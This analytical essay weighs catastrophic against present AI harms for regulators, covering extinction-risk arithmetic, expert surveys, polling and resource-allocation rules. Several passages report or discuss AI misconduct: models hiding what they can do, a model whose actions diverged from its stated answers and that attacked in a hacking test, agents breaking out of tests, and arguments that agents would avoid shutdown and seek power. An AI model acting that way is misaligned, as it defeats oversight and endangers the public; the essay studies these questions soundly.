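The main argument for putting catastrophes first is that a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a smaller, certain loss. It relies on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and a policy would remove one hundredth of that chance. With eight billion people alive, the policy would save 800,000 lives on average (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01). If the chance of extinction is only one in a million, the same policy would save 80 lives on average.

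The result depends as much on what the policy achieves as on how likely the disaster is:

| Chance of extinction | Lives saved if the policy removes 1/100 of the chance | Lives saved if it removes 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 16 million | 160,000 |
| **1%** | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| **0.12%** | 96,000 | 960 |
| **One in a million** | 80 | 0.8 |

The 20% and 0.12% are forecasts reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone, so the table may overstate how many deaths these forecasts imply.

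A policy can also do harm, for example by driving AI development to a country with weaker rules. In that case, a higher chance of extinction makes the policy worse.

### Counting only people alive today

The calculation does not need to include future generations. In Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, including them raises the loss from destroying the Earth to roughly 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the figure for people alive at the time. But Kent also asks who suffers that loss if those people never exist.

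Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should leave these future people out. Including them could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for permanent underground colonies, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley use the method by which US agencies already judge safety rules:

1. A package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters costs less than $400 billion over ten years. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
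2. On average, this saves about 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Benefits that arrive later count for less. At a discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, $646 billion remains.

The package therefore passes the test even if benefits to foreigners are ignored. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and the package would cost more than it was worth if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the spending, so the result provides little evidence about AI regulation in particular.

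*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones, an economist, ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mainly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average partly reflects Jones's choice to let the risk range from 0% to 2%.

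### Why waiting is dangerous

A government can end its delay of a model if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. Jones cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology more slowly when its harms are irreversible.

Preparing also takes time. If a government needs five years to pass a law, hire specialists and learn to test models, and starts only when the danger appears, it will be unprepared for five years. Price points out that institutions existed to weigh the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, although they failed. In 2024 Price saw no equivalent for AI, though AI safety institutes now do part of that work. Elected officials have little reason to hurry because, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, they may not plan far beyond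 the current administration. These delays are a good reason to start early, though they don't show how large the effort should be.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a version of the objection that ordinary good government would be enough. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only because of human frailty, and society already has other reasons to reduce that frailty, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. That conclusion is doubtful, because although more careful companies and officials would help with most AI harms, someone would still have to build a laboratory that can detect whether a model is hiding what it can do.

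### Losses too large for a company to pay

Companies have weak incentives to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they own. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Spending $50 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore benefit society but lose money for the developer's shareholders.

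The company's executives would also die if humanity went extinct, which gives them some reason to be careful. But their deaths would be only a tiny part of the total loss, while their company would bear the whole cost of slowing down. Competition makes this worse. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse", in which the developer that most underestimates the danger is most likely to release a dangerous system.

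Fines and lawsuits work better for many present harms than for catastrophes, because a company can usually afford to pay for the damage, as the lender Earnest did. But they deter other companies only if someone detects the harm, so the incentives to prevent present harms can be weak too. For catastrophes, the government has to act before the harm, by requiring tests or insurance, or by taxing the activity. Jones suggests, as one possibility, taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

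### Price's reply to *Nature*

Replying to the 2023 *Nature* editorial, Price argues that even a low probability of doomsday justifies serious attention because the loss would be so large.

Price compares the debate to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. With existential risk, dismissing a real danger is the worse mistake, so Price puts the burden on people who want to dismiss it. Price thought the editors of *Nature* had not met that burden, because they dismissed the warnings without assembling expertise to match that of the scientists who gave them, such as Stuart Russell.

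Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights. Price treats that rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. A one in ten million chance of extinction would still mean 800 deaths on average. The comparison is loose because the aviation figure is for a single flight, while the AI figure would cover a whole technology.

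This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants to stop discussing the risk, but it doesn't show that regulators should put catastrophe first. Price himself recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

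Participants rated only the kinds of AI risk they knew about, so each of the 24 kinds was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The average estimated chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new measures, and for five with them.

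| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities, such as deception** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Concentration of power** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 16.6% | 7% |

The threshold for a "catastrophe" here is far below extinction. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democracy. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people and, by one estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite, cost the United States $16 trillion. An event with 1% of that cost would pass the financial threshold even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already caused that much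 damage in a year. The 21.5% therefore shouldn't be used in the calculation of lives saved by preventing extinction.

The estimates may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, many had chosen to take part, and earlier research found that such experts expect extreme outcomes more often than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of a much larger catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths, was 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The same events could also cause several of the catastrophes, so 18 risks above 10% do not make at least one catastrophe nearly certain.

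The survey supports the concern about incentives, since participants thought users and the public were most exposed to AI risks but developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. It gives less support for choosing between familiar and catastrophic harms, because inequality and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

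### Unstable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows the probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Survey answers vary widely, which supports their objection. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the organisers of an event at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, though people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that experts' answers change substantially with the wording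 of a question, and that experts have no track record of predicting AI with human-level general abilities.

Price replies that rough probabilities are unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. Uncertainty also does not show that the risk is low. A government can sometimes avoid estimating the risk by working out how high it would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the policy has to save 1,000 lives on average. If the government counts only 330 million Americans and ignores the delay before any benefit, the policy is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above about one in 3,300. The sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is about one in 830, so both they and the worried group could support the policy.

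But if the policy removes only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the chance of extinction has to be above 3%, and the two groups would disagree again. Estimates of a policy's effect therefore matter as much as estimates of the danger, and they have no better track record.

### Tiny chances of huge losses

If tiny probabilities count, someone could demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, but says it does not apply to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That reply relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

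A better reply is to count only the lives of people alive today. Tiny probabilities dominate when the calculation includes 10¹⁷ future lives, so a government that leaves those lives out largely avoids the problem. The loss then cannot exceed eight billion lives, and a small enough probability makes the danger unimportant. In Jones's model, under his standard assumptions, the best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

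### The cost of precaution

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Suppose medicines designed with AI would save a million people a year. A policy that delayed them by a year would lead to a million deaths, more than the 800,000 it would prevent, on average, by reducing the risk of extinction. Advanced AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, as *ARCHES* notes.

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. People who are fairly relaxed about risk would accept 33%, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether they die from cancer or from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for society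 should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The gap between these answers is a good reason not to base policy on any single model.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar comparison for science as a whole. It estimates that scientific progress would stop being worthwhile if the dangers it created raised mortality by about 0.12%. Forecasts that included the views of biology experts implied an increase of only 0.002–0.04%. If those forecasts are right, a general slowdown in science would do more harm than good.

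These results are an argument against stopping AI or delaying it for a long time, but a much weaker one against protecting a model's weights from thieves or requiring companies to report serious incidents, which need not delay a medicine. Growiec and Prettner also consider a world in which nobody can stop AI development. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if the risk is near the bottom of AI experts' range of estimates. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which no known policy can do.

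### Would AI systems seek power?

Forecasts of extinction often assume that advanced AI systems would try to take power from people. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, divides the argument into six claims about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
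4. Some agents with the wrong goals seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the support for the third and fourth claims. Defenders of these claims point out that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad agrees, but argues that this does not show that most intelligent agents would pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them rob banks, because people also care about others and the law.

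The researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose between two others. Shutting down comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these outcomes, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping more options open.

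Thorstad objects that an agent could avoid shutdown without seizing control of the world. Thorstad also argues that counting the possible rankings is weak evidence of which ones training will produce. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most possible rankings of those four acts put a crime first, but most people do not have such preferences. In another example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to go there, so either engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless or the counting does not predict what agents will do.

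These objections are convincing against the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad's evidence about real models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answers do not always match its actions, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5. Mythos 5's attacks in the recreated British hacking test were still far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

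Doubting one claim lowers the overall probability but doesn't make it zero. If each of Carlsmith's six claims has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 12%. Lowering one of those probabilities to 10% reduces the overall chance to about 1.7%. Thorstad's critique also does not apply to the danger of engineered pandemics, because a person who uses AI to make a pathogen already wants to do harm.

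Thorstad and Price disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad says the argument for existential risk must be strong enough to justify so much policy interest, while Price wants a strong argument before anyone dismisses the risk. Price's standard makes more sense for measures that require little sacrifice, such as testing models for signs of power-seeking, and Thorstad's for measures that require a lot, such as halting development.

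### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree. The study used language models to break down and compare the arguments of guests on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, and 26% concerned forecasts. Current facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%, both less than their share of what the speakers said.

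The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and says there is no second chance after an existential failure. Evidence about how fast AI abilities develop, and whether people can contain smaller failures, could therefore narrow their disagreement more than further moral argument. Agreement may still come slowly, since Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion between opposing experts in an earlier project produced little of it.

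The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues compared people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, not about which harms to regulate first. Two people could agree on how likely each harm is and still disagree about priorities if one of them thinks the state must stop violations of rights before it tries to save the most lives.

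## Does concern about future catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Many critics of the 2023 extinction warnings thought they did harm by drawing attention away from problems such as discrimination and surveillance. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Some critics added that AI companies benefited. People who took the warnings seriously replied that the public can worry about two things at once, but neither side offered much evidence.

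Richards and colleagues suggested in their *Noema* essay that one concern could draw attention from another because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. But that doesn't show which subject loses out. Worry about extinction could displace worry about biased software or about something unrelated to AI, or it could make people more curious about everything AI does. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

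The distraction claim can mean at least three things:

1. People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms.
2. Journalists and politicians who discuss catastrophe spend less time on present harms.
3. Governments and donors who pay for work on catastrophe give less money, staff and legislative time to present harms.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while their legislature spends its session on engineered pandemics.

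### Experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

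In Study 1 (February 2024), 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so in Study 2 (May) they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 (June), they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05.

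| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5)** | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| **The same (1–10)** | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5)** | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| **The same (1–10)** | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
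| **Impact of immediate harm (1–10)** | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they made people more concerned. People generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

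One result, from Study 2, points towards distraction, but Study 3 did not repeat it. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the threshold for significance. The effect is plausible, since a biased hiring decision may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the Study 3 figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among the Americans in that study. Study 3 included no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect confined to Britain, though nothing else suggests one.

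These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because each participant read the headlines only once. They also took place in the first half of 2024, when few people had seen an AI agent do anything alarming on its own.

The experiments also measured how concerned people were about each harm, but politics often depends on which harm they would put first. If concern about extinction rises and concern about discrimination stays the same, discrimination can lose its place on the agenda. A newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may also have to drop one about wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group read, so their design could not detect whether stories about one harm displaced stories about another.

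### Opinion after September 2026

Attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon gave his warning after months of news about agents breaking out of tests. If fear of catastrophe displaced everyday worries, those worries should have eased that month.

Concern about future catastrophe apparently did not draw attention from present harms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. The comparison with March covers only one broad question, so it could miss a fall in concern about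 a particular harm, such as discrimination.

Other polls from that autumn also found both kinds of worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people and were also concerned about jobs. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a Chapman University survey published in October found Americans more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that concerns centred on privacy and trust.

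Concern about future catastrophe and concern about present harms had also risen together before September. YouGov polls found more Americans concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, and slightly more who were very concerned about particular effects of AI, though fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But a common cause, such as growing distrust of AI companies, could raise both concerns even if one slightly suppressed the other.

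The two worries also overlap politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. That question covered every kind of risk, so some Democrats may have been thinking of extinction.

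Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the wording. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about technology in general and found that 41% were concerned it would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. People may say they are "concerned" about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a different question, so the difference between it and YouGov's 41% does not measure the effect of the September news.

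### Concern that does not become a priority

Few people who expect a catastrophe treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both.

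A campaign against biased software probably competes for voters' attention more with rents and hospital waiting lists than with a campaign against extinction. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 81% of adults listed difficulty in spotting fake news among the negative effects of AI, and 77% listed the use of personal data without consent (ONS, 2026). But the issues they most often named as facing the country were the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%).

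Campaigners have tested which AI harms would move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

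Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These rankings are relative, so a theme could come last and still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower a theme's score. For example, a message about an AI therapist did so poorly that the mental health theme's score rose to average without it.

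The message tests show which harms might motivate people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They do not show whether concern about extinction distracts people from present harms, because nobody checked whether reading about extinction weakened the effect of a message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, take extinction seriously but still advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They think public pressure over familiar harms will also help to produce rules against catastrophic ones. If campaigners follow that advice, fear of extinction could lead to more publicity for present harms.

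### News and politics

The spring of 2023 offers a rough test of whether the debate about extinction drew public attention away from present harms. Google searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly after the March open letter and the May statement. During those months and afterwards, searches for five well-known critics of present harms, including Emily Bender and Buolamwini, stayed about the same or rose, as did searches for five organisations that work on such harms. Several of these critics also gained Twitter followers faster.

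A statistical model of search data from January 2022 onwards gives mixed results after adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by an estimated 0.2, which could easily be chance. The estimates for most of the other subjects were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

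These figures are weak evidence. The statistical model relies on the assumption that no outside event affected both kinds of search, but a new AI model or a lawsuit could easily have done so. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI. More importantly, a critic can become famous for arguing about extinction. Somebody who looked up Bender in June 2023 because she had mocked the extinction warnings was not necessarily reading about wrongful arrests.

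There may also have been little public attention to divert from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that stories about harm to identifiable people raised more public interest in regulation than the warnings of extinction had.

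The political record of 2023 is similarly mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights, although introducing a bill takes little effort. But at Bletchley in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with those harms. An international summit is a sensible place to discuss dangers that cross borders, but this agenda left less time to discuss discrimination.

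Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought extinction warnings had not crowded out other campaigns in either policymaking or public opinion. In his view, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's judgement, but it carries some weight because he gave up a position he had publicly defended.

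### Money, staff and legislative time

The version of the distraction claim that matters most to regulators is about resources, and it has the least evidence. The available figures come mostly from charitable grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but didn't say when they would spend it.

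These grants make it unlikely that donors abandoned present harms in 2023. But they cover only a handful of recipients, and foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the money may reflect earlier priorities. They also don't show what the recipients would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. Environmental policy has the same problem. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries while governments focused heavily on climate change, but it might have fallen faster if they had worried less about the climate.

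There seems to be no good count of how much government spending, regulatory staff or legislative time goes to each type of AI harm. Even if there were, people could draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors, with 18 working on present harms and two on catastrophic risks. The legislature, alarmed about extinction, funds ten more, and the agency assigns seven of them to catastrophic risks and three to present harms. The share of inspectors working on present harms falls from 90% to 70%, which a critic could call distraction. But the number working on present harms rises from 18 to 21, so a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software has a better chance of getting help.

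If the legislature had provided no extra money and the agency had moved seven of its 18 inspectors, the loss would have been real. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need staffing records from before and after a surge of alarm. Ideally, they would compare them with records from similar agencies whose budgets the alarm did not affect.

Distraction is more likely to affect legislative time than money, because a legislature can increase an agency's budget but cannot easily add weeks to its session. A committee that spends three days hearing evidence on runaway AI has three fewer days to hear evidence on hiring software, unless it drops something unrelated to AI. Researchers could start by using such committees' public calendars to count the hours spent on each kind of harm before and after September 2026.

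## How can a regulator divide limited effort between known and uncertain harms?

To divide its budget, an agency needs to know what the next inspector or dollar would achieve in each programme, which depends partly on how much it is already doing there. Knowing which harm is worse is not enough. Suppose everyone at the agency agreed that an AI catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than all the discrimination by hiring software in the country. If 50 people were already testing frontier models and a 51st would mostly repeat their work, a new inspector would still do more good auditing employers.

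### A hundred inspectors

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff, who can either audit hiring software or test frontier models. Both programmes have diminishing returns. For example, the first few auditors check the worst employers, and later ones find milder cases. In this example, the benefit of *x* auditors is 3√*x* and the benefit of *y* testers is √*y*, in the same units. These figures are invented, and someone more worried about catastrophe could swap the two formulas.

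| Auditors | Testers | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 80 | 20 | 31.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The best split is 90 auditors and 10 testers. This beats assigning all 100 people to the stronger programme, because the hundredth auditor adds only 0.15 to the total, while the first tester adds 1. The agency should keep moving people until one more would add the same in either programme. With *x* auditors and *y* testers, an extra auditor adds about 3/(2√*x*) and an extra tester about 1/(2√*y*). These are equal when there are nine auditors for every tester.

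Rough estimates are good enough for the agency, since a split of 80 and 20 instead of 90 and 10 loses only about 1% of the benefit. The agency also doesn't have to be sure that testing works. If testing is equally likely to be worth nothing or 2√*y*, its average value is still √*y*, so 90 and 10 remains the best split on average, even though the ten testers achieve nothing half the time.

This result may not hold if a testing team must reach a minimum size to be useful. A team without a biologist, for example, may learn nothing about whether a model helps to make pathogens. If testing needs at least 20 people, the agency should still hire 20. If it needs 36, the total is 30 (3√64 + √36), the same as 100 auditors would achieve alone. If it needs more than 36, the agency should leave testing to someone else or share a team with another agency. Hiring five testers would be worse than hiring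 none, because they would add nothing and the total from the other 95 staff would be 29.2.

If each new auditor achieved as much as the last, splitting the staff would also lose its advantage, and all of them should go to the better programme. The calculation also measures wrongful rejections and deaths in the same units, which people who hold the rights-based view would partly refuse to do.

The hardest part in practice is estimating how much one more auditor would achieve. If 20 auditors recover $10 million for job applicants, they average $500,000 each, but the 21st might recover far less. An agency could test this by adding auditors in one district and comparing it with a similar one. No such comparison is available for catastrophes. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of the available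 measures as uncertain and use a survey of 24 American experts to identify the most promising ones.

Some writers think the stakes make such comparisons unnecessary. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Even a 5% chance of some benefit, they write, would justify a measure many times over. But the same argument supports every measure that might help, so it does not help a government decide which to fund first. Experts are also scarce. Winter and Bullock note that recruiting them takes years, and an expert who joins one team is not available to another.

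### Four decision rules

A regulator has to make decisions even when it cannot estimate the odds of a disaster. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that might help a novice make a pathogen. Publication is worth $2 billion to society if the model is harmless, but leads to a pandemic with a net cost of $1 trillion if it is dangerous. The regulator can allow publication, ban it, or order a six-month hold for tests. The hold costs $300 million in delayed benefits. The tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, in which case the regulator bans it.

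| Decision | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish now** | +$2 billion | −$1 trillion |
| **Hold and test** | +$1.7 billion | Zero if the tests catch it, −$1 trillion if they miss it |
| **Ban** | Zero | Zero |

The four best-known rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice | What the regulator must know | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost-benefit analysis** | Depends on the odds | The size and rough probability of each outcome | The plausible odds are too wide to favour one choice |
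| **Precautionary principle (strict form)** | Ban | That a serious danger is credible | Banning is dangerous too |
| **Maximin** | Ban | The worst outcome of each choice | The ban gives up large benefits to avoid a remote danger |
| **Keeping options open** | Hold and test | Which mistakes are reversible, and what waiting will reveal | Waiting reveals little, or the harm comes first |

**Cost-benefit analysis** weights each outcome by its probability. Here, publishing is best if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about one in 2,700, holding and testing is best if the chance is between that and about one in 120, and a ban is best if the chance is higher still. The regulator needs only enough evidence to tell which of these three ranges the probability falls in.

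The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. But the method does not help if a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion.

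Scholars disagree about whether regulators are ever completely unable to assign probabilities to harms. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, follows the economist Milton Friedman, who thought people could be treated as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, which does not mean they know the odds. In practice, though, the two would often ask regulators for much the same thing. Sunstein still thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually give at least a range, while Phillips-Robins wants agencies to justify a policy in words as well as numbers when the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

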